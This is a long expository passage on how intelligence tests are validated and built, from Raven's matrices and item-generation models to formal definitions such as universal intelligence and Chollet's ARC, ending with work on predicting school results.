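Applying these conditions to real tests is difficult because researchers don't know the probabilities, only how many people got each question right. If 100 people in each group try each question, a success rate of 40 per cent has a typical error of about 5 percentage points, so a difference between 35 and 45 per cent could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the error falls to about 1.5 points, and the same difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

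Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a statistical method for this problem. The method estimates the probabilities while imposing the order that conjoint measurement requires. Domingue tried it in simulations, then applied it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. An earlier dissertation of the same title (Domingue, 2012) examined what happens when testers use Rasch's model on answers that do not fit it. The estimates place people of low ability too close together. But these distortions had only small effects in simulations of how officials use scores to judge schools and teaching programmes. Assuming equal intervals may therefore do little harm in practice, even if the assumption is wrong.

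A later simulation study, *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, tested how many people such checks need. With 250 people, the method often missed violations of double cancellation built into the data. With 1,000, it detected them quite consistently. IQ test publishers standardise their tests on samples of about that size or larger, so the checks are feasible. But none of these studies used an IQ test, and the results for a reading test would not carry over to a battery of very different tasks.

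Borsboom and Mellenbergh had answered an earlier version of Michell's charge in 2004. They agreed that it applies to classical test theory, which assumes so little that no data could refute it, and to the many psychologists who add up answers without justification. They denied that it applies to item response models, which psychometricians regularly reject because the data do not fit. Tests of fit examine the assumption of quantity only together with the assumptions of a single latent variable and a particular curve, but scientists can never test a hypothesis entirely in isolation. Borsboom and Mellenbergh added that Rasch's model is a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error, because its parallel curves mean that ability and easiness add together.

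They are right about Rasch's model, because answers can refute what it implies about the trade-offs. Their defence works less well for the two-parameter model. Its curves cross, so the trade-offs need not be consistent, and the distances depend on the choice of an S-shaped curve. Stretching the scale and reshaping the curves to match would leave the fit unchanged, so testing the assumptions together cannot reveal a mistake in the spacing.

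Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argued that measurement doesn't require additivity. If intelligence exists and comes in amounts, it may still affect different questions in different ways. A question that tempts clever people to overthink would break the rule of double cancellation, but it might still be informative about their intelligence. Failing a test of additivity would therefore not prove that intelligence has an order but no amounts. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis that intelligence is a quantity harder to refute and provides no evidence for it.

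Michell considers the conjoint tests second best because they still rely on people's errors to detect the quantity. He thinks the evidence will be compelling only when a psychological theory predicts the results. Psychologists can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but not what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability. He quotes Boring, who in 1920, three years before defining intelligence as what the tests test, warned against looking to mathematics for a precision "not present in the psychological setting of the problem". A theory that met Michell's demand might predict that the same gain in ability makes up for one added rule in a pattern puzzle, whether the puzzle already has two rules or four.

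## Tests built on a theory of how people solve the problems

Psychologists come closest to the kind of theory Michell wants with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles made of abstract patterns. John Raven, a student of Spearman's, ranked six types of problem by difficulty using his intuition and clinical experience, not such a theory. The makers of later versions chose which problems to keep and how to order them by how many people got them wrong. Half a century after the first version, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) worked out how people solve the problems in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*.

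### Solving a pattern puzzle

Each puzzle is a grid of three rows and three columns with the bottom right cell missing, and the person picks the missing cell from eight options. In one example, every row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, and the lines are dark in one cell of the row, striped in another and clear in the third. The lines are vertical in the first row, horizontal in the second and slanted in the third. The missing cell must be a square with dark, slanted lines. Some wrong options fit only some of the rules, so a person who notices just the shapes may choose a square with the wrong lines.

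Carpenter and colleagues found that five kinds of rule cover nearly all the puzzles in the version for able adults:

- **Constant:** a feature stays the same along a row but changes from row to row.
- **Progression:** something grows or shrinks in steps, such as one, two and then three black squares.
- **Addition or subtraction:** the first two cells of a row combine to make the third.
- **Three values:** each row contains the same three things in a different order.
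- **Two values:** an element appears in two cells of a row and is missing from the other.

Researchers recorded the eye movements of 12 students who solved 34 puzzles while talking aloud. The students compared neighbouring cells in pairs, scanned the rows repeatedly, and found the rules one at a time. When a puzzle had two rules of the three-values kind, they took about ten seconds to state each rule. When it had three such rules, they took about 24 seconds for each. They scanned rows about 7 times for puzzles with one rule, 11 times for two and 25 times for three, but each comparison of two cells took about the same time. The harder puzzles therefore seemed to need more of the same small steps.

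The number of rules alone, excluding constant ones, accounted for 57 per cent of the differences in error rates between puzzles. People also have to work out which shapes belong together. In one puzzle containing rectangles, curves and straight lines, grouping the shapes by name doesn't reveal the rules, and you can find them only by looking at the horizontal and vertical elements separately.

Carpenter and colleagues thought puzzles with many rules are hard mainly because people lose track of which rules they have found and what remains unexplained. They called keeping track of these things goal management. To test the idea, they taught 45 students a fixed strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a pile of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The strategy leaves little to discover, but it splits the task into smaller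 ones that the person has to remember. Errors on this puzzle correlated with errors on Raven's test at .77, about as highly as two sittings of Raven's test correlate with each other. With so few students, the true correlation could easily be .6, but even that would be high for two such different tasks.

### Two programs

Carpenter and colleagues turned their account into two computer programs made of if–then rules. FAIRAVEN, which they wrote to perform like the median student, compares neighbouring cells, groups shapes mainly by name and looks for four of the five kinds of rule. It solved 23 of the 34 puzzles, the same as the median student. It cannot handle an element missing from one cell or regroup shapes it has grouped wrongly, and it fails when it has to check too many rules at once. BETTERAVEN looks for one rule at a time, keeps a record of its goals, can backtrack from a wrong guess,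 and also looks for the fifth kind, the two-values rule. It solved 32 puzzles, about as many as the best student, and failed only on the two that did not fit the five kinds of rule.

It is not hard to write a program that matches a score, especially after studying students on the same puzzles, as Carpenter and colleagues had. More detailed comparisons are better evidence. For 52 of 59 features of the puzzles, BETTERAVEN found the rule that the better students most often described. But FAIRAVEN failed on none of the easier puzzles and 90 per cent of the harder ones, while students near the median failed on 17 and 70 per cent. The programs also started from written descriptions of the cells and a ready-made list of rules, so they don't explain how anyone sees the shapes or thinks of a kind of rule for the first time.

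The most informative results came from removing or limiting BETTERAVEN's abilities. Without the two-values rule, it solved 23 puzzles. With that rule, but able to hold only four rules before it started to lose its goals, it solved 24. Two people could therefore get almost the same score for different reasons, one because he cannot think of a certain kind of rule and the other because she loses track of her goals. It is hard to tell which from Raven's own puzzles, because most of those that use the two-values rule combine several rules. A tester would need to write puzzles that each contain only one of these difficulties.

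### Writing questions from the theory

In 1983 Susan Embretson proposed dividing construct validity into two parts. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge people use to answer the questions. *Nomothetic span* concerns what the scores correlate with, such as school marks or other tests. In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* (2004), she explained that under Cronbach and Meehl's approach most of the evidence arrives only after the test exists, too late to help anyone write the questions. If testers understand construct representation first, they can decide what a test should demand. For example, a test that uses many simple rules and no abstract ones would depend on working memory but hardly on abstraction.

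To do this, they need to know how much each feature of a question adds to its difficulty. Gerhard Fischer published a method for estimating this in 1973, the linear logistic test model. It keeps the Rasch model's curve but treats the difficulty of a question, b, as a sum:

b = Σ q_k·η_k + c

Here q_k is the number of times feature k occurs in the question, η_k is how much each occurrence adds to the difficulty, and Σ sums over all the features. The constant c sets the zero point of the scale. Suppose the only feature is the number of rules, each rule adds .6, and c is −1. A puzzle with three rules then has a difficulty of 3 × .6 − 1 = .8. A person at level 0 has a .31 chance of solving it, compared with .45 for a puzzle with two rules and .20 for one with four. Each additional rule multiplies the odds of success by about .55.

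This is close to what Michell asked for, since the same gain in ability always makes up for one more rule. That could easily be wrong. In the eye-movement experiment, students failed 29 per cent of puzzles with one rule of the three-values kind, 29 per cent with two, and 66 per cent with three. In a second experiment, with 22 students, the figures were 25, 21 and 77 per cent. A second rule seems to have made the puzzles no harder, while a third seems to have made them much harder. But some of the puzzles with three rules also had misleading layouts, so the number of rules may not explain the jump.

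Embretson first tried to predict the difficulty of Raven's puzzles from the number of rules, whether the rules were abstract, and whether the shapes overlapped, merged or were distorted. These features accounted for 79 per cent of the differences in difficulty. When she replaced the number and abstractness of the rules with an estimate of memory load, the figure was 81 per cent. She then wrote 150 puzzles of her own, which she reported in 1998. She drew up 30 blueprints, each with its own combination of features, and made five puzzles from each using different shapes.

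By her account, the same features predicted the difficulty of the new puzzles nearly as well. Blum and Holling (2018), in *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package*, cite a lower figure from another of her articles, a correlation of .77 for 36 puzzles, or 59 per cent of the variance. Even that is impressive, since the makers of most tests cannot say why one question is harder than another.

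She later analysed 90 of the puzzles with a model that also predicts each puzzle's slope, which is how sharply it separates people. Each rule added about .72 to a puzzle's difficulty, and an abstract rule added another .78. On a scale where 0 means treating all the puzzles as the same and 1 means giving each its own difficulty and slope, the model with these features scored .74, and a model with a separate difficulty and slope for each blueprint scored .94. Puzzles from the same blueprint were therefore much alike in difficulty and slope even when their shapes differed, as the theory predicts, but the features did not capture all the differences between blueprints.

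The analysis also showed why some puzzles worked badly. Overlapping, merged or distorted shapes made the slopes flatter, so a tester who wants to measure reasoning has grounds to avoid them. Terman's procedure could show him that a task worked badly, but not what to change.

Embretson acknowledged that her approach takes a lot of initial work and suits existing kinds of question best. For a new kind of question, testers would still have to collect correlations to show that the scores are useful. Her theory guided how she wrote matrix puzzles, but matrix puzzles were used in intelligence tests because they correlate well with other tests.

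### Puzzles made by rule

Questions written by people are expensive, partly because 30 to 50 per cent of them typically fail when testers try them out. If testers could predict the difficulty of new questions, they could skip much of this trial and error, and a computer could write each question during the test to suit the person taking it.

Yang, Sanyal and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems*, trace this work to 1986, when the psychologists Hornke and Habon had university students write 648 puzzles by following a fixed procedure. The students chose rules from a list, the direction in which each applied, and how to combine them. These choices accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences in difficulty. Later researchers automated the writing. One program made 840 puzzles that were about as hard as Raven's originals. In another set, puzzles became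 much harder when irrelevant features also varied at random.

Blum and Holling wrote a free program, IMak, that makes puzzles with nine rules, such as turning a shape or moving a dot. In their test of 23 puzzles on 307 people, the rules accounted for 55 per cent of the differences in difficulty, but nine meaningless features would account for about 40 per cent by chance. The estimated effects of some rules also changed between samples. Turning a small trapezium a short way anticlockwise added 1.40 to the difficulty in an earlier study, but made puzzles slightly easier (−.26) in the new one. Blum and Holling could not explain the change.

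Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, reanalysed a test made by combining five kinds of rule with four principles of drawing and layout. The people who took it came mostly from schools and clubs for the gifted. The linear logistic test model accounted for 83 per cent of the differences in difficulty among the puzzles, but there were only 18 puzzles, so few that nine arbitrary features would account for about half of the differences. The model's difficulties also correlated at .89 with those in a separate group tested online, but that group solved the same puzzles. To show that the model works for new puzzles, researchers would have to predict the difficulty of puzzles they had not used to estimate it.

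Researchers on other projects have also found it easier to write a coherent set of questions than to predict their difficulty. In *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (2022), 219 of 220 new matrix puzzles fitted a two-parameter model, but the puzzles were somewhat easier than the researchers had expected. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* (2019) applied the linear logistic test model to number series, using features such as the type of arithmetic and the number of steps. The model needed extra terms for combinations of fractions with particular operations, because their effects did not simply add up.

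Researchers have tried to estimate difficulty with large language models, without a theory of how people solve the questions. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave the best result on reading and writing questions. Its ratings agreed with the real difficulty levels at .58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty, perhaps because more capable models find most of the questions easy. In *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), models instead simulated students at several levels of ability. The correlations with real difficulty were encouraging but not good enough for exams with serious consequences. Difficulty depends on who is answering, so predicting it requires some account of how weaker solvers go wrong.

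### Right answers by another route

A process theory applies only to people who solve the questions in the way it describes. Carpenter and colleagues, who studied college students, noted that low scorers more often look at the options early and try to eliminate some of them. In a study of 425 navy recruits, researchers presented Raven's puzzles in a training programme that discouraged such shortcuts. The correlation between Raven's test and a broad set of aptitude tests rose from .08 to .43 among recruits in the lower half and did not change among those in the upper half. The puzzles had apparently been measuring something different in the weaker solvers until they learned the stronger solvers' method.

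Puzzles can also have shortcuts that their makers did not notice. Yang and colleagues describe RAVEN, a large set of computer-made matrices for training artificial intelligence. Its makers built every puzzle from rules much like Carpenter's, but they produced each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer, so the right answer was the option most similar to the others. Programs that saw only the options, and so could not use the rules, learned to choose correctly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. When other researchers replaced the options, the programs' success rate fell below 20 per cent, not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

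Peters and Crutzen's narrative response models can be used to look for problems in any test. *Then a miracle occurs* (2025) describes a narrative response model as an account of how a question works, which connects the definition of the attribute being measured to the answers people give. For repeating digits backwards, the account might be that a person hears the digits, holds them in order, and reads them off from the end without losing the rest. Researchers can base the account on expert knowledge, existing theory and evidence, or what they observe. They then check it by interviewing people about how they answered, or with experiments and computer models, and revise the question, the definition or the account.

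Carpenter and colleagues did much the same for matrices, in far more detail. The method would make testers state how they think people solve the problems, which they usually leave unstated, and someone can show that the account is wrong. But a vague account could fit almost any answer. For an IQ battery, defining intelligence is the harder part. An account of the digits question would start from the ability to hold and rearrange information, and testers would still have to explain why that ability, vocabulary and block puzzles all belong to intelligence.

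### Why questions are hard and why people differ

The height of the bar predicts almost perfectly how hard a high jump is, but it doesn't explain why one person jumps higher than another. A formula for the difficulty of puzzles has the same limit. In the linear logistic test model, a puzzle's features explain its difficulty, b, but the person's level, θ, is still a single unexplained number. Even if the features accounted for every difference in difficulty between puzzles, θ could reflect working memory, patience or practice.

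Carpenter and colleagues proposed that people score differently because they differ in goal management and abstraction. If goal management were the main reason why extra rules make puzzles harder, working memory should matter more as the number of rules rises. In the newer research that Preuß and Preckel review, this did not happen consistently, and the correlation between working memory and matrix scores varied widely from study to study. One of the few studies that measured the ability to discover rules found no significant correlation between that ability and scores on Raven's test, although scores correlated more strongly with working memory when people learned the rules beforehand. An extra rule may thus make a puzzle harder for nearly everybody without explaining why some people do better than others.

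Preuß and Preckel also tested how the difficulties combine. They reasoned that, under Carpenter's account, a person who misses one rule fails the puzzle, so the chances of success on the separate parts should multiply, as they do in process overlap theory. A multiplicative model accounted for 49 per cent of the differences in difficulty, compared with 83 per cent for the additive one. In an ordinary regression, adding terms for combinations of features did not improve the prediction either.

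This is fairly weak evidence against the multiplying version. Everyone in the study had the rules explained first, so few people would have failed because they could not think of a rule. The two kinds of model can also give very similar predictions. In the invented example, a person at level 0 has chances of .60, .45, .31 and .20 of solving puzzles with one to four rules. If the person instead had a .68 chance of finding each rule and needed all of them, the chances would be .68, .46, .31 and .21.

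In *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, a study of spatial ability, Embretson wrote that many experiments had shown that changing a question's features changes how people solve it, but few had examined whether it also affects which people do well. She thought this effect might be small, because scores on mental tests correlate positively anyway. If a matrix test with many simple rules and one with a few abstract rules ranked people in the same order, a theory of how people solve them would explain the questions but little about why some people do better than others.

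Experiments could show whether goal management causes the differences between people. For example, researchers could let some people write down each rule as they find it, so they don't have to remember it. If the gap between strong and weak solvers then narrowed on puzzles with many rules, memory would partly explain the gap. If everybody improved by the same amount, memory would help explain why the puzzles are hard but not why people differ.

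### A theory of the brain as the basis for a test

Matrices are only one kind of question in a battery, and a theory of intelligence would have to cover the others too. In 2007 the neuroscientists Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed a broader theory, the parieto-frontal integration theory, after reviewing 37 brain-imaging studies. They argued that differences in intelligence depend on a network linking the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, with the frontal lobes. Areas at the back and sides process what a person sees and hears, parietal areas combine and abstract this information, frontal areas test possible solutions, and another frontal area helps select one answer and suppress the rest. Jung and Haier also considered the quality of the nerve fibres connecting these areas important.

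These stages resemble what Carpenter's students did, but they are much less specific. The theory doesn't imply that a puzzle with three rules should be harder than one with two, or by how much. A test writer could use it to choose tasks that require both abstraction and testing guesses, but most would choose such tasks anyway.

Testers could instead score the brain directly, for example from the activity or connections in the network. They would need to know whether a higher measurement indicates more or less intelligence, but high scorers have shown less activity in some studies and more in others. They would also have to decide how much weight to give each part of the network, and the obvious choice is the weights that best predict IQ. The result would be an estimate of IQ from a scan, with any faults IQ has as a measure of intelligence.

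Akbay recognises that the theory has this problem, because it takes its idea of intelligence from the existing tests. He still thinks it could lead to progress because it draws on so many kinds of observation. He also thinks that intelligence research would have done better to build tests on cognitive processes and to look for interventions that improve problem solving or learning. The theory could help researchers build such tests. They could use it to predict that two tasks with nothing obvious in common, such as following changing instructions and learning an artificial grammar, depend on the same connections, and then check whether people who are good at one are good at the other and whether damage to those connections impairs both. If such predictions succeeded for tasks not chosen for their correlation with IQ, testers would have a reason other than past correlations to put those tasks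 in a battery. So far the theory mainly describes where differences in test scores show up in the brain, and it is not detailed enough to build a test on.

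## Tests derived from a formal definition of intelligence

Embretson used a theory to write matrix puzzles, but not to decide that they belonged in an intelligence test. Some computer scientists have started from a formula that defines intelligence and tried to derive from it which tasks a test should contain and how much each should count. They wanted to compare machines with people and with other machines, and IQ is unsuitable for this because it gives a position within a group of people.

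### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a program. The environment, μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each turn, and the agent earns a dollar if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

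V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment. Total reward is capped at 1 in every environment so that success in one is comparable with success in another. Σ sums the results over every environment that a computer could simulate.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment μ. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a program for an irregular string of the same length has to contain nearly the whole string. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight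 of about a millionth.

They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people who see the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We reject 58 because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated, and it would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. An agent that expects simple rules will do well on average if simple environments count most.

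The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, but it misses patterns over several turns and doesn't plan. In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting and none for climbing, but a large one for sliding down on the next turn. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much reward as resting for two turns. A greedy agent mostly stays at the bottom, and one that looks two turns ahead climbs. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

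Unlike the psychologists' definitions, universal intelligence specifies in principle which tasks belong in a test and how much each should count, without relying on teachers' opinions or correlations. It includes every task that a computer can simulate and weights each one according to its complexity.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a definition of intelligence, not a theory of the processes that produce it. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Most people would hesitate to call it intelligent, but Legg and Hutter reply that if an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care how it does so. Someone who knew Anna's and Ben's universal intelligence would therefore still not know why Anna solved a puzzle that Ben could not.

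### Why nobody can calculate it

If a researcher has a 50-bit program for an environment, the environment's complexity is at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, she would have to rule out every shorter program. She can run them all, but some will never stop, and there is no general method for determining which of those still running will eventually produce the environment. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore not computable, and neither is Υ.

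Legg and Hutter compare this to testing for randomness. Nobody can prove that a long sequence of digits has no pattern, but statisticians can check it for many patterns and gain confidence. Similarly, a tester could try an agent in a large sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on such a test and found that building one was "not straightforward". The estimate also depends on the sample, since an agent could do well in the chosen environments and badly elsewhere.

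### The choice of a reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This hardly matters for many purposes, but in this formula a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold, which can change the ranking of agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

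Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Suppose that a clever agent scores .7 with ordinary weights and a dull one scores .3. Now take an environment in which the first move decides everything, where "up" leads to the highest reward for ever and "down" to none. On some reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it gets 99.9 per cent of the weight. If the clever agent happens to begin with "down" and the dull one with "up", their scores become

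.001 × .7 = .0007 and .999 + .001 × .3 = .9993.

Leike and Hutter also considered AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had designed, which by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. If AIXI uses an unsuitable machine to form its expectations, its score on the original one can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. It then assigns a probability close to 1 to losing all future reward if it departs from some fixed policy, so it never does. Conversely, for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

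The machines in these proofs are contrived, and a defender of the tests can ask testers to use a natural one. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The theorems don't establish whether agents would rank differently on the machines that programmers use. Researchers could check that by scoring the same agents on several of them.

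The preference for simple environments is also open to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on prediction and choice with missing data, supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A person's life may depend much more on a few complicated environments, such as a family or a workplace, than on millions of simple ones. Legg and Hutter's weights are a choice, as Terman's tasks were, although Legg and Hutter state theirs explicitly.

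### Letter series of known complexity

By 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already built a usable test from similar ideas, the C-test. It consists of letter series like those in ordinary IQ tests, but a formula determines how complex each one is before anyone tries it. The formula counts both the length and the running time of a program that generates the series, so a computer can calculate the complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It combines two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one moving forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

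The designers used a series only if one continuation was clearly simpler than any other. That gives each question a single right answer and makes the choice of reference machine matter less. Legg and Hutter called the results for people "intuitively reasonable", and people's scores correlated with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The correlation shows that the formula produces questions that work much like those written by IQ testers. It is weaker evidence that the definition of intelligence behind the questions is right, because many IQ tests contain series, and people's scores on two sets of series should correlate whatever intelligence is.

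In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe a fairly simple program that scored respectably on IQ tests by exploiting the small number of formats in which most of the questions come. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) noted in *Comparing humans and AI agents* that similar programs could do well on the C-test. A person who is good at letter series is usually also good at vocabulary and arithmetic, but a program written for letter series may be able to do nothing else.

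Legg and Hutter objected that the C-test is passive, because the person only predicts what comes next and cannot affect it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed an interactive test in *Measuring universal intelligence*. The 2011 paper reports the first trial of a simplified version.

### Twenty people and a simple program

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested 20 researchers, teachers and doctoral students from a university department. Each saw coloured squares on a screen and could move between some of them. Two other figures, Good and Evil, moved in a fixed, repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the squares they visited. The players did not know which figure was which. They did seven exercises, each with three to nine squares and 20 to 80 moves. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random would average zero.

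The designers excluded environments in which a player could get stuck with good or bad rewards whatever it did next. This also rules out environments like the one in Leike and Hutter's example, where the first move decides all later rewards.

The other player was Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation. It averaged .259 and the people averaged .237, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roughly as expected, both did worse when the pattern of moves was more complex. The correlation between complexity and score was −.26 for people and −.44 for the program.

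The Q-learning program did about as well as people from a university department, so it was about as intelligent as they were if the test measured universal intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. The result was also doubtful because the test used only a few, much simplified environments, and the researchers had picked the program's settings from 400 combinations to suit this kind of task. People also carried over habits from one exercise to the next, while the program started afresh. But the researchers doubted that a longer test with harder patterns would favour people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult.

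They were judging the test by an opinion they already held, as Binet had judged his by teachers' opinions. That is sensible at an early stage, but it means the formula had not yet replaced ordinary judgment as the standard. The result also cannot show whether the fault lay in the approximation or the definition. A definition that counts success in all simple environments may itself put people close to simple programs, and Legg and Hutter had suspected that people might not score very high.

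In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) wrote that formal definitions of intelligence had influenced how researchers think about intelligence, but that the use in practice of tests derived from them "has been very limited".

### Skill for a given amount of experience

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a different definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its makers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or by programming in the solution. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which takes general ability. A chess program need not have learned anything. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

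value × skill × G / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. P is the system's prior knowledge of the task, E is the relevant experience it receives, and G is the difficulty of generalising, or how far the solution goes beyond the training examples. Chollet measures all three as shares of the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

Suppose this program has 100 bits and that value and skill both equal 1. A learner starts with 20 bits of knowledge, gets another 40 from the examples, and works out the last 40 itself. Its result is .4 / (.2 + .4) = .67. A slower learner needs the same information twice, so its E is .8 and its result is .4 / (.2 + .8) = .40, although it ends up just as skilled. A learner with 95 of the 100 bits built in has at most 5 to work out, so its result is at most about .05.

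Chollet also disagreed with Occam's razor. Suppose a learner knows that the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next point, −0.1, is also true, this rule fails, but a longer program that stores the known points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. He thought preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that the simplest rule leaves out.

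Chollet's formula cannot be calculated either, since it uses the same kind of complexity. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their values. He accepted this and said that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. To compare machines with people, he proposed using tasks that matter to people and require only knowledge that infants probably have.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet followed his definition of intelligence with a test of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The solver then has three attempts to produce exactly the right "after" for a new grid. One puzzle requires completing a symmetrical pattern, and another requires moving a red shape until it touches a blue one.

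Several features of Chollet's puzzles come from his definition of intelligence. Every puzzle is different and has only a few examples, which limits the experience a solver can draw on. Chollet listed the knowledge that the puzzles assume: objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He also kept 200 puzzles secret so that programmers could not build the answers into their programs.

An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it leaves out the definition's terms for prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. Chollet named the lack of a measure of generalisation difficulty as a weakness, and admitted that nobody had shown what ARC scores predict. He thought a better test would let solvers ask for more examples and count how many they needed, which would be much closer to the formula. The format came from Raven's matrices. He argued that a program that solved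 ARC would be widely useful, because people's scores on similar tests predict how they do on other mental tasks. By his own argument about chess, this pattern in people need not hold for machines, and he called his claims "highly speculative".

Later results support this caution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that systems with enormous computing power defeated the first version, which prompted the second, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of its private puzzles. That score is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, because the competition limited computing power and commercial models had passed that figure by early 2026. A third version uses small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, a format closer to the one Chollet had wanted.

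Chollet's formula does not count computing power, so a system that solves a new puzzle from three examples by trying millions of programs can still count as efficient in its use of information, however much electricity it needs. He mentioned computing power as something others might add. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the systems built for these puzzles, found that some with similar accuracy differed in computing efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. It also found that methods did not transfer well from one version of ARC to the next. This supports a worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

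### Factor models of AI benchmarks

Other researchers have looked for structure in machines' scores without defining intelligence, as Spearman did with schoolchildren's scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted six structural models to the answers of more than 4,000 language models to questions from a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. The structural model with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark did best. On answers held back for testing, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors also reached 95 per cent but fitted the correlations worse, so the general factor helped more to describe the scores than to predict them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor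 on the same leaderboard seems to be mostly a stand-in for a model's size, the number of adjustable values in it. His statistical model, in which size affects several abilities and the abilities affect the scores, predicted results on left-out benchmarks better than models based on size trends did. Engineers can change a language model's size, a likely cause of the general factor, and see what happens to the scores, which psychologists cannot do with people. The 4,000 models are less evidence than they seem, because many of them are modified copies of a few originals.

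## What prediction and comparisons between groups show

Chollet had hopes for his puzzles because similar tests have predictive value in people. Researchers can measure how well a score predicts an outcome without a theory of intelligence, using only the scores, the outcomes and a large number of people.

### School results at sixteen

In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children. At 11 the children took the Cognitive Abilities Test, a battery of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning problems. At 16 they sat national examinations called GCSEs, and the study covered 25 subjects. According to Thompson's *IQ and GCSE results in England r=0.81* (2013), the researchers did one factor analysis on the parts of the test and another on the most commonly taken exams, then found a correlation of .81 between the two factors.

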